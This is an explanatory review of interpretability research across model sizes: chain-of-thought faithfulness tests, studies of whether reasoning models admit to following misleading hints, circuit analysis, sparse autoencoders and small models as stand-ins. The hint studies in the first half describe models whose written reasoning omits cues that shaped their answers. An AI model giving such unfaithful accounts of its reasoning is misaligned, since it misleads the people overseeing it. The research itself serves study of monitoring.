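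A model's written reasoning can shape its answer while leaving out a cue that influenced it, or it can mention the cue when the model was already confident in its answer before reasoning. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) put misleading cues into multiple-choice questions and tracked each model's confidence in its final answer as it reasoned. On commonsense questions, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek's much larger R1, often grew more confident in the cued answer as it reasoned, even when it never mentioned the cue. On graduate-level science questions, in the cases where Alibaba's QwQ-32B mentioned using the cue, it was already confident in the cued answer before it wrote anything.

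### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard tests of whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. The truncation test cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and asks for an answer. If the model gives the same answer with most of its reasoning missing, the missing part probably made little difference. The other test inserts a mistake and lets the model continue from there. In one example, the model had to calculate 24% of 30%, and the correct answer was 7.2%. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, so the model calculated 6%. That was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67%.

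Lanham and colleagues ran both tests on a model with 175 billion parameters. Their score is roughly the share of answers that change, averaged over the places where they cut the text or added a mistake. On algebra problems it was 0.44 for truncation and 0.52 for mistakes. On easy school science questions it was only 0.02 and 0.07.

Lanham and colleagues did not run these tests at other sizes because of the computation required. To compare models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, they measured only how often a model's answer with full reasoning differed from its answer with none. The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest one on seven of eight tasks, and more often than any other size on six. On addition problems, answers changed less often as models grew and as the sums got easier. They concluded that larger models often produce less faithful reasoning,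 and that smaller ones may be preferable when faithfulness matters.

A model that can answer without the steps will look unfaithful if the test is whether reasoning changes its answer. Accuracy alone limits how often that can happen. On the easy science questions, the 175-billion-parameter model was right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning, so it was right both times on at least 92% of the questions, and its answer could have changed on at most 8%. On the algebra problems, reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%, so at least 15% of the answers must have changed. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning written after the answer is settled may still be faithful, just as a person who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can give an honest account of how to work it out.

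### A correction that tracks accuracy

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size comparison on open models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Llama 2 models changed their answers less often as size increased from 7 to 70 billion parameters. In a set of Pythia models, answers changed most often at about 1 billion parameters, so 13 billion is not a special size.

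The smallest Pythia models rarely changed their answers for a different reason: they tended to pick the same letter whatever the question. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this habit, though not for accuracy itself. They shuffled the answer options, asked again without reasoning, and counted how often the model chose the same letter:

$$\text{corrected unfaithfulness}=\frac{\text{share of answers that reasoning leaves unchanged}}{\text{share of letters that shuffling leaves unchanged}}$$

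After the correction, the small models no longer looked especially unfaithful. But the corrected score was closely related to accuracy, with an R² of 0.74, compared with 0.025 before the correction. (R² is the share of the variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line fit to the other.) An example with three imaginary models answering four-option questions shows why this might happen.

| Imaginary model | Unchanged by reasoning | Unchanged by shuffling | Corrected score |
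|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Picks letters at random | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Always right | 100% | 25% | 4 |

Any model that ignores the question scores 1, and a model that is always right scores 4, the worst possible result for it, whatever reasoning it writes. Bentham and colleagues concluded that researchers should be wary of using answer changes to judge faithfulness. The original result is therefore good evidence that large models often don't need their written steps on easy tasks, but little evidence on whether small models describe their thinking more accurately.

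### Tasks that need the written steps

One way around the objection is to use problems that no model can solve without writing out steps. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) uses problems that involve following a series of swaps. With four or more swaps, capable models that wrote no steps were right 4.1% of the time, about the same as guessing among the 24 possible outcomes (4.2%). Because the correct state after every swap is known, the researchers could replace one step in a model's own reasoning with a wrong but possible state and check whether the model continued from it.

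On these problems, reliance on the written steps rose with capability and then leveled off, the opposite of the trend that Lanham and colleagues reported. The two results are compatible because large models can skip the steps when a question is easy for them, but follow the steps more reliably than small models when they have no alternative. Some models could still solve problems with only two swaps without writing out the steps. Accuracy without steps on those problems ranged from 9% to 58% across the Qwen3 models, depending on size.

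An answer can also depend on the last line of the reasoning without depending on the rest. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) therefore separately assesses whether the reasoning's conclusion follows from its earlier steps and whether the final answer follows from the reasoning. This distinction matters for small models because, in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), smaller models relied more on the final part of the reasoning, while larger ones were more sensitive to earlier steps. When the researchers inserted a wrong final value, models often copied it. A small model that copies the last number it wrote would do well on a test of whether its answer depends on its reasoning, but a reader would learn very little about where the number came from.

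In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict the model's final answer from partial reasoning. They compared R1, which has 671 billion parameters, with student models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions. The larger the model, the more accurately a probe could predict the answer at the start. For the 1.5-billion-parameter student, the probe's accuracy began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. Results were similar across the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter students.

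A separate language model that read only the text generally identified the answer later than the probe did, but the gap was smaller for the smaller models, especially early on. Boppana and colleagues take this to mean that small models' reasoning reflects their current beliefs more faithfully. The difficulty of the questions probably matters more than size itself. R1 itself had a large gap on general-knowledge questions but almost none on graduate-level science questions, where it had to work out the answers. The science questions were too hard for the small students, so Boppana and colleagues left them out of the size comparison.

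### Whether the reasoning admits to a hint

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) is the largest comparison of disclosure. It tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints toward a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favored that answer, and another claimed to come from a stolen answer key. When a model switched to the hinted answer, a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, checked whether the written reasoning mentioned relying on the hint. It checked 10,276 such cases, which excluded those from a hint that only reordered the options.

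The models' written reasoning mentioned relying on the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, and model size explained little of the difference (R² = 0.07). The two models below 10 billion parameters, OLMo-3-7B-Think and Nemotron-Nano-9B, scored 56.9% and 60.9%, while two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

These figures depend heavily on how the cases are classified. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), classified the same cases in two other ways. One method searched for set phrases such as "the professor suggested". The other ran the same search, then passed the cases without a match to a panel of three language models.

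| Model | Phrase search | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 70.9% | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 37.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 55.1% | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |

On disclosure, the larger OLMo model is 24 points ahead of the smaller one according to Claude and 8 points behind according to the panel method. Both results come from the same transcripts, so whether size appears to improve disclosure in this family depends on the scoring method.

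The methods differ mostly in what they count as an admission. If a model writes "the professor says C, but let me check" and then reasons its way to C, the phrase search counts an admission, while Claude may classify the reasoning as not relying on the professor. For the professor hint, the panel method found admissions in 97.3% of cases and Claude in 53.9%. In 883 cases only the panel method found one, and in two cases only Claude did. The panel was also given at most 4,000 characters of each text, although both OLMo models typically wrote more than 3,000 tokens, so it could have missed late admissions. Young did not have people label a sample, so we can't tell which method was more accurate.

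### Which parameters to count

The R² of 0.07 also depends on the measure of size. Young used active parameters, the number a model uses for each token. Six of the 12 models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, has 117 billion parameters but only 5.1 billion active ones, so Young's measure ranks it as smaller than OLMo-3-7B-Think. Its disclosure rate of 84.9% therefore counts against an effect of size, but would support one if the measure were total parameters, because GPT-OSS-120B would then be one of the larger models.

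The result depends heavily on whether size means active or total parameters. Excluding Seed-1.6-Flash, whose size ByteDance has not disclosed, the published figures give an R² of 0.07 for active parameters and 0.55 for total parameters, both on a logarithmic scale. With the panel method's rates instead of Claude's, total parameters still give 0.49. So the claim that size explains little holds for active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token, but looks wrong for total parameters.

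Results from eleven models are not enough to establish that having more total parameters causes better disclosure. The five models with more than 100 billion total parameters are also the five most accurate, and they come from companies that may train their models differently. Among the six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, disclosure rates range from 56.3% to 81.0% and don't clearly follow size. Training probably accounts for some of this spread, since Qwen3.5-27B scored 12 points higher than QwQ-32B, an older and slightly larger model from the same family.

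People who read only the final answer see far fewer mentions of hints. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for hint-related keywords separately in the reasoning and in the answer. In 88.3% of the cases where a hint changed the answer of OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, the reasoning mentioned the hint and the final answer did not. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figure was 58.9%. Hiding the reasoning in an app would remove more mentions of the hint for the larger model, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

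### Reasoning copied from a larger model

According to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), the main way to teach small models to reason is now to train them on the long reasoning of a strong model. The small model learns to produce the strong model's text, which may describe steps that the strong model needed but the small one doesn't carry out. The text may also omit steps that only the small model carries out.

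Students do seem to depend on their written reasoning. The three R1 students that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested, with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, changed their initial answer after reasoning in 65% of cases. Ordinary chat models did so in 25% of cases, and models trained to reason by reinforcement learning in 24%. But much of the difference comes from very poor initial answers. On five-option commonsense questions, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 20% without reasoning, which is what guessing gives, and 66% with it. A random first guess would differ from the final answer 80% of the time. Without reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter student scored only 19% on these questions but 86% on a law-school reading test. It can evidently answer directly in some settings, so its 19% may be due more to the prompt than to a lack of knowledge.

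The student models disclosed their use of some cues more often than others. The table gives the share of cue-driven answers for which the model stated in its reasoning that it had used the cue, as judged by GPT-4.1 and adjusted for random changes. The metadata cue was an answer key hidden in formatting code.

| Model | Professor, commonsense | Professor, science | Metadata, commonsense | Metadata, science |
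|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (not distilled from R1) | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.17 |

When the small students followed the professor, their written reasoning mentioned it about as often as the large student's did, and far more often than that of a chat model of similar size. When they used the metadata, their reasoning almost never mentioned it, much less often than the large student's did. A study that tested only one of these cues would have found either no effect of size or a large one, depending on the cue.

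The reasoning a student model learns to copy does not necessarily describe its own computation. The clearest evidence comes from Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, who trained students on questions about overlapping events. Some students learned from the correct answers alone. Others also learned to first write a short piece of reasoning that named the type of question and the relevant fact. This reasoning was always correct for one group and deliberately wrong for another, but it was still followed by the correct answer.

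| Student | Answers only | Correct reasoning | Wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |

The two smallest student models answered more accurately after training on wrong reasoning than on correct reasoning. One question was where a man had worked while he was also employed at a university. The 1-billion-parameter student's reasoning cited his time at an air force college as the fact needed. Its final answer, a museum in Armenia, was correct but did not come from that fact.

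On another dataset, of web-search questions, correct reasoning raised accuracy by about 5 to 6 points over wrong reasoning. The experiment also used two-line templates and deliberate errors, whereas models distilled from R1 learn from long reasoning that usually leads to the answer. It shows that imitation alone doesn't guarantee a true account of how a model reached its answer, but it can't show how often ordinary distilled models give a false one.

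Distillation may pass on some of the teacher's attention patterns as well as its wording. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) compared which sentences of the reasoning received the most attention in a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student. Distillation raised one measure of agreement from 0.70 to 0.78, so most of the agreement existed beforehand. Both models were also processing the teacher's text, not the student's own, and attention is weak evidence of what a model uses. A stronger test would replace steps in the student's own reasoning, as in the swap problems, and check whether its answers follow the changes more closely than they did before distillation.

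## Circuits in small and larger models

A model's written reasoning may describe steps that the model never carried out, so some researchers search the network for circuits, the components that produce a particular behaviour. Most of this work uses small models, because finding a circuit means running the model many times with different parts altered. How far the findings apply to larger models depends on whether those models solve the same tasks in the same way.

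### Finding and testing a circuit

The most studied task is choosing the right name. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers measure this behaviour by subtracting the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary". They also prepare a corrupted sentence with the opposite answer, for example by changing the second half to "Mary gave an apple to".

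They run the model on both sentences and save every component's output. To test one attention head, they run the original sentence again but replace that head's output with its output from the corrupted run. If the model's preference for "Mary" shrinks, the head contributed to it. A simpler test is to set the head's output to zero, but this can give later layers unfamiliar input, just as deleting words does in a removal test.

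Swapping components one by one takes at least one run per component, and Pythia-6.9B has 1,024 attention heads. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of each swap all at once, so the number of runs doesn't grow with the size of the model. One version averages gradients over several steps, as integrated gradients does for input words.

Once every component has a score, researchers keep the top-scored ones and give all the others their corrupted outputs. The question is then how much of the behaviour the kept components recover. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit methods, define the faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a model *N* as

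$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m*(*N*) is the logit difference in the intact model, *m*(*C*) is the difference with only the circuit intact, and *m*(∅) is the difference with every component corrupted. Suppose the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" is 3 in the intact model, 2 with only the circuit intact, and −3 with every component corrupted. Faithfulness is then (2 + 3) / (3 + 3) ≈ 0.83. It can exceed 1 if the discarded components lower the logit difference. A score near 1 doesn't prove that the circuit is complete, because two missing components with opposite effects can cancel out.

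A circuit can explain a behaviour only if the model has that behaviour, which limits what researchers can study in the smallest models. Mueller and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) chose the right name 92% of the time but got at most 10% of arithmetic problems and 6% of multiple-choice questions right. Qwen2.5-0.5B chose the right name 99% of the time and solved 37% of addition problems.

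### The same algorithm in different heads

In 2022, Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 Small predicts the name. Some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice. Inhibition heads pass this information to mover heads, which attend less to "John" as a result. The mover heads copy the name they attend to, which is now "Mary".

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the same circuit in GPT-2 Medium (354 million parameters). It had every type of head that Wang and colleagues had described, but one type behaved differently. In GPT-2 Small, "negative mover" heads attend to all the names and make the model less likely to predict them, perhaps to avoid overconfident predictions. In GPT-2 Medium, the one active negative head attended only to the repeated name and had a larger effect on the final choice than any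 other head.

Merullo and colleagues also report that the circuits for two different tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of their heads (25 of 32). This figure does not compare model sizes, because GPT-2 Small was too poor at the second task, naming the colour of an object from a list, to be included.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues compared more model sizes in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). They looked for circuits at many points during the training of Pythia models, which share the same training data, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each circuit was the smallest set of connections they found that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. The tasks were choosing names, choosing "he" or "she", matching verbs to subjects, and finishing sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

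On the name task, the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters used much the same algorithm. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each step's effect came from the expected types of head. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that make the final choice. The circuits differed in small ways. For example, Pythia-160M's circuit lacked the heads specialized in detecting duplicate words that the larger models had.

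The heads doing each job changed during training, even within one model. In Pythia-160M, one head started copying names after about 4 billion training tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance held up. A researcher who knows the algorithm in a small model therefore has a good idea of which algorithm to look for in a larger one, but still has to find the heads that carry it out.

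Circuits in larger models also had more components. The correlation between model size and the number of components was 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for names and verbs, and 0.9 for years. If these figures cover the six Pythia sizes in this range, correlations below about 0.81 could easily be due to chance, so only the correlation for years is clearly significant. Larger models have more heads in total. Pythia-1.4B has 384 and Pythia-160M has 144, so a circuit with twice as many heads in the larger model would still be a smaller share of that model.

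All four tasks are easy enough for small models to solve. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which models can solve in more ways, may show different trends.

### Does attention design matter more than size?

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that the design of a model's attention layers affects how hard its circuits are to analyse more than its size does. Researchers often assume that circuits become harder to analyse as models grow. In standard attention, each head computes its own queries, keys and values. The queries and keys determine how much attention each token gets, and the values carry the information that the head passes on. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. Pythia uses standard attention, while Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, with six or seven query heads sharing each set.

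Venkatesh tested three sizes of each family on choosing the name, induction, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. In the induction task, the model sees a random sequence containing "A B", later sees "A" again and should predict "B". For each task, Venkatesh ranked the heads by importance and removed them in that order until the model had lost 80% of its performance. The table shows how many heads this took. The second-to-last column uses the facts that each model knew, and the last column uses the facts that all three models in its family knew.

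| Model | Names | Induction | Facts the model knew | Facts the family knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | no circuit found | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Qwen2.5 needed fewer removals than Pythia at every size and on every task. At about 1.5 billion parameters, induction took 6 removals in Qwen2.5 and 22 in Pythia. Size had no consistent effect within either family. Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in very few heads, which would make many current large models easier to study than researchers expect.

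However, each removal disables more attention heads in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia, because it removes a set of values shared by six or seven query heads. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 56 shared sets (two in each of 28 layers), so six removals can disable up to 11% of its attention heads. In Pythia-1.4B, 22 removals disable 6%. At about 7 billion parameters, the figures are up to 5% for Qwen2.5 and 3% for Pythia. If each removal in Qwen2.5 hit a different set, its induction circuits are no more concentrated than Pythia's as a share of the model.

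The results on names and facts have a different problem. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, the most important head for both tasks is in the first layer. Every later layer builds on the first, so removing part of it may damage the model's processing of any text. In each model, the top heads for names and for facts also belong to the same set, which supports this explanation. Choosing between "Mary" and "John" has little in common with recalling the capital of France, so this set probably does something both tasks need, such as basic processing of the input.

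General damage would also explain why the Qwen2.5 results were the same for both sets of facts, which Venkatesh interprets as a sign of a stable circuit. As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer, which did no harm. This shows that not every head is essential, but not that the first-layer heads are specific to these tasks. A better control would measure how well the model predicts ordinary text without the first-layer heads.

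The smallest Qwen2.5 model avoids this problem, since its top head for names is in the last layer and its top head for facts is in the fifth. But the paper is inconsistent about how many removals factual recall took in this model. The results table and one passage of the text list one, while another passage lists eight. The difference matters because Venkatesh describes a sudden change between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, from a more spread-out circuit to a single bottleneck. If the correct number is one, the count doesn't change. There is still evidence that the location changes with size within this family, since removing all first-layer attention reduced factual accuracy by 36% in the smallest model and by 97% and 93% in the larger two.

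The Pythia results on facts are also hard to interpret as circuit sizes. Pythia-6.9B needed 4 removals on the facts it knew and 93 on the 84 facts that all the Pythia models knew, so the choice of questions changed the result far more than model size usually did. Pythia-160M needed 135 of its 144 attention heads removed. Either its heads hardly matter for these facts, or the ones that matter were ranked near the end.

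Even if all the counts were reliable, they couldn't show that attention design is the cause. Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method. The fact task also gave Pythia sentences to complete but gave Qwen2.5 questions. Model families with the same type of attention can still differ widely. Integrated gradients, for instance, worked much better on GPT models than on OPT models, although both use standard attention. A fair test would require training two models that differ only in their type of attention.

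### Carrying a circuit over to a larger model

If larger models use the same algorithm in different places, a researcher might be able to learn which parts of a small model correspond to which parts of a larger one. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried this with a learned map. They began by scoring every attention head and MLP layer in the small model for a given task. For Llama-3 1B, this gives a list *s* of 528 scores. Multiplying it by a matrix *W* gives 700 scores, one for each component of Llama-3 3B. A sigmoid function then turns each score into a number *m_j* between 0 and 1, which sets how much of component *j*'s original output to keep:

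$$\tilde{A}_j=m_j\,A_j^{\text{clean}}+(1-m_j)\,A_j^{\text{corrupt}}$$

Training adjusts *W* so that the larger model, running on these mixed outputs, makes the same predictions as it does when intact. A penalty on the average *m_j* stops the map from keeping everything. The method doesn't need a known circuit in the larger model, but it needs many runs of that model during training. It therefore saves computation only if researchers reuse the map for many tasks.

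To score the results, Shao and colleagues used the circuit performance ratio (CPR), a measure from Mueller and colleagues. CPR is the area under the line that plots faithfulness against the share of top-ranked components kept, from 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 50%, and then 100%. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. A useless ranking still scores 0.25, because faithfulness reaches 1 when every component is kept, and the area under the line from 0 at 50% to 1 at 100% is 0.5 × 0.5.

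The table gives CPR for the move from 1 to 3 billion parameters. In the "zero-shot" setting, they trained the map on five of the six tasks and tested it on the sixth. "Direct attribution" uses gradients to score the larger model's own components. For the scrambled scores, they trained the map normally but shuffled the small model's scores before the test.

| Method | Names | Multiple choice | Addition | Subtraction | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge | Average |
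|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Scrambled scores | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Direct attribution | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Learned map, zero-shot | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The map beat direct attribution on average, so direct attribution is one way of finding a circuit and not really the upper bound that Shao and colleagues call it. Nearly all of the map's gain comes from arithmetic, where direct attribution scored no better than a random map in this model. On the other four tasks, direct attribution was slightly ahead, averaging 0.44 to the map's 0.41.

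The two methods also have different goals. Direct attribution uses gradients to estimate each component's effect, while training adjusts the map to preserve the larger model's predictions. Optimizing a set of components this way is an established method of finding circuits, and Mueller and colleagues found it to be among the best. The map may therefore have performed better because of how it was trained, not because the small model contributed useful information.

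Shao and colleagues suggest instead that small models give cleaner signals about which components matter, but their arithmetic results make this doubtful. When they reversed the direction and used Llama-3 1B as the target, direct attribution with a closely related method scored only 0.25 on both addition and subtraction. If the small model's scores couldn't identify its own arithmetic circuit, they are unlikely to cleanly describe the larger model's.

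The scores carry some information, since scrambling them lowered the average from 0.44 to 0.30. But they may serve mainly to identify the type of task. The zero-shot training for addition included subtraction, so the map could have learned which components of the larger model handle arithmetic and then selected them again. The map scored only 0.31 on the name task, which has no similarly close match among the other five tasks. A useful control would be to train a set of components on the other five tasks using only the larger model. If that scored 0.44 too, the small model would be unnecessary.

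The results for other pairs of models are weaker. The table gives averages for the same scoring method. Those for Qwen-2.5 leave out addition.

| Small model → larger model | Direct attribution | Learned map, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B → 3B | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3, 1B → 8B | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3, 3B → 8B | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B → 3B | 0.87 | 0.29 |
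| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B → 3B | 0.87 | 0.31 |

The map did about as well on the 3-billion-parameter Llama (0.44) as on the 8-billion-parameter one (0.46). Shao and colleagues conclude that transfer weakens as the gap in size grows because they measure the map's score as a percentage of the score for direct attribution. That percentage falls sharply from the smaller model to the larger one because direct attribution did much better on the larger model. The map also did better on the 8-billion-parameter model when it started from 1 billion parameters than from 3 billion, even though the gap in size was wider.

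The table shows a large difference between model families. On Qwen-2.5, the map was barely better than random at any gap, while direct attribution worked well. Direct attribution is therefore the better way to find a circuit in these Qwen models, and the compute it needs is manageable at 3 billion parameters.

The GPT-2 results are the most informative because Merullo and colleagues had already shown that GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium choose names in the same way. The zero-shot map from Small to Medium scored 0.25 on this task, no better than random, while direct attribution scored 1.42. Even a map trained on the name task scored only 0.22. The method can therefore fail to find an algorithm in the second model even when both models share it.

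### Features in models of different sizes

Attention heads and MLP layers are coarse units, and each may do several unrelated things. Single neurons, whose importance can shift under quantization, often respond to unrelated inputs too. A sparse autoencoder tries to split a layer's activity into features that each represent one thing. It is a small separate network that turns the layer's output *x* into a long list of feature strengths and then rebuilds *x* from them:

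$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}})\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function σ sets weak features to zero, and training penalizes the number that remain, so only a few features are active for any token. Researchers try to label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. To check how much information the autoencoder loses, they put its reconstruction back into the language model and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

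Google's *Gemma Scope* releases are well suited to studying the effect of size because they apply the same method to several models in one family. The first, *Gemma Scope* (2024), covers the versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It compares how accurately the autoencoders reconstruct activity in both models, but rates how understandable the features are only in the larger one. *SAEBench* (2025) tests these autoencoders on both models and finds several trends that hold at both sizes. Results also vary substantially between layers of the same model, so a difference found by comparing one layer from each model could easily be due to the choice of layers rather than model size.

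Google DeepMind (2025) announced the second release of Gemma Scope in December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes autoencoders for five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It reports how often features are active at different sizes, but measures how understandable they are only in the 1-billion-parameter model. In that test, a language model described each feature and then used the description to predict which texts would activate it. Rarely active features were somewhat easier to describe. Repeating the test on the other four sizes would show directly whether features in small models are easier to understand.

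*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examines whether automatic labels for features still hold when the text changes language, script or wording. The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, and the central pattern was the same in the 1- and 12-billion-parameter models. At least for this question, testing only the smallest model would have led to the same general conclusion.

How much a training method improves autoencoders can also depend on model size. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) tested a new rule that scores a feature by the direction of the layer's activity and ignores its strength. On a test of how well the single best feature identifies a concept, the rule improved results by 5.3% on Qwen3-1.7B, 11.7% on Qwen3-4B and 9.2% on Qwen3-8B. Each figure is an average over three autoencoder sizes, and autoencoder size made no consistent difference.

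On Gemma 2 2B, the gain was only 3.4%, which the paper attributes to the model's narrow layers. But its layers are wider than Qwen3-1.7B's (2,304 numbers per token, compared with 2,048), so by this reasoning its gain should have been larger than Qwen's 5.3%. The model family probably matters too. In the deeper layers of Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-6.9B and Falcon-7B, the advantage disappeared.

It is also unclear whether sparse autoencoder features are better than raw neurons for explaining a model. Mueller and colleagues tested how well different methods locate a specific concept inside a model and found that these features did no better than neurons.

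### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Two models have different heads and features, but they can read the same prompt. That makes it much easier to use a small model as a stand-in when the goal is to score parts of the input. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, did this for questions about supplied documents. The score they wanted for each sentence was the drop in the log probability of the large model's answer when that sentence is missing:

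$$\tau_i=\log p(R\mid Q,C)-\log p(R\mid Q,C\setminus s_i)$$

Here *R* is the answer, *Q* the question, *C* the documents and *s_i* the sentence. The calculation takes one run per sentence, which requires a lot of compute for a model with 70 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues therefore had a smaller model from the same family score the large model's answer instead of generating its own. They measured how removing each sentence changed the probability that the smaller model assigned to that answer.

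On HotpotQA, whose questions require information from more than one paragraph, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model. Scores from the 1-billion-parameter Llama correlated at 0.88 and took about one-seventieth of the computation. The models that Shi and colleagues compared agreed much less, but they came from different families, and the scores were for single words.

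A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the small model finds every important sentence. Most sentences have scores near zero, so a few large scores can produce a high correlation. Liu and colleagues found that the ten sentences the 8-billion-parameter model scored highest included 85% of the sentences that were unusually important to the large model, so an explanation based on those ten would miss the other 15%.

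One remedy is to use the small model only to discard unimportant sentences, then score the rest with the large one. This corrects the scores of the remaining sentences but can't recover any that the small model wrongly discarded. Keeping half the sentences preserved about 90% of the important ones. Using small models together with other shortcuts, such as scoring whole paragraphs first, made the calculation more than 300 times faster.

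Small models are well suited to standing in for a large one on this task, because the answer is in the documents and any competent model should rely on the sentences that contain it. Liu and colleagues found that their faster methods matched the sentences people had marked better than they matched the large model's own scores. A stand-in may therefore be least reliable when an explanation is most needed, such as when the large model relied on a misleading sentence that the small model ignored. Testing this would require questions that the two models answer differently.

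*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to LIME and SHAP. It uses cheaper models to explain the answers of expensive ones and tests whether the explanations remain faithful.

Researchers can also use small models to estimate how training data affects a large one, since retraining the large model on many versions of its data costs too much. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) compared models with as few as 57 million parameters to one with 760 million. Changes in the training data generally affected small and large models in similar ways, but the effects on the smallest models could differ. How closely the models matched on individual examples also depended heavily on the test set, so researchers need to recheck a small model that works for one kind of text before using it for another.

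## Training small models to be explainable

Most of the methods described so far explain models that developers trained only to give good answers. Developers can also train a model to give better explanations, or design it so that people can read part of its computation. Small models suit these experiments because retraining them takes relatively little compute. It is hard to tell whether the training made explanations more faithful or only raised the score on a test.

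### Copying a teacher's attributions

In *AD-KD*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a student model to match both its teacher's output probabilities, as in ordinary distillation, and the relative importance the teacher gives each input word. The teacher was BERT (110 million parameters) and the student was a 6-layer version with 66 million.

They scored each token with integrated gradients, once for every possible answer, and rescaled each list of scores to length 1 so that only the relative importance of the tokens counted. The student minimized

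$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{logit}}+\beta\,\lVert\tilde{A}^{t}-\tilde{A}^{s}\rVert_2$$

The first term penalizes wrong answers, and the second penalizes differences from the teacher's probabilities. The last term is the distance between the teacher's scores and the student's. The numbers α and β set the weight of each term.

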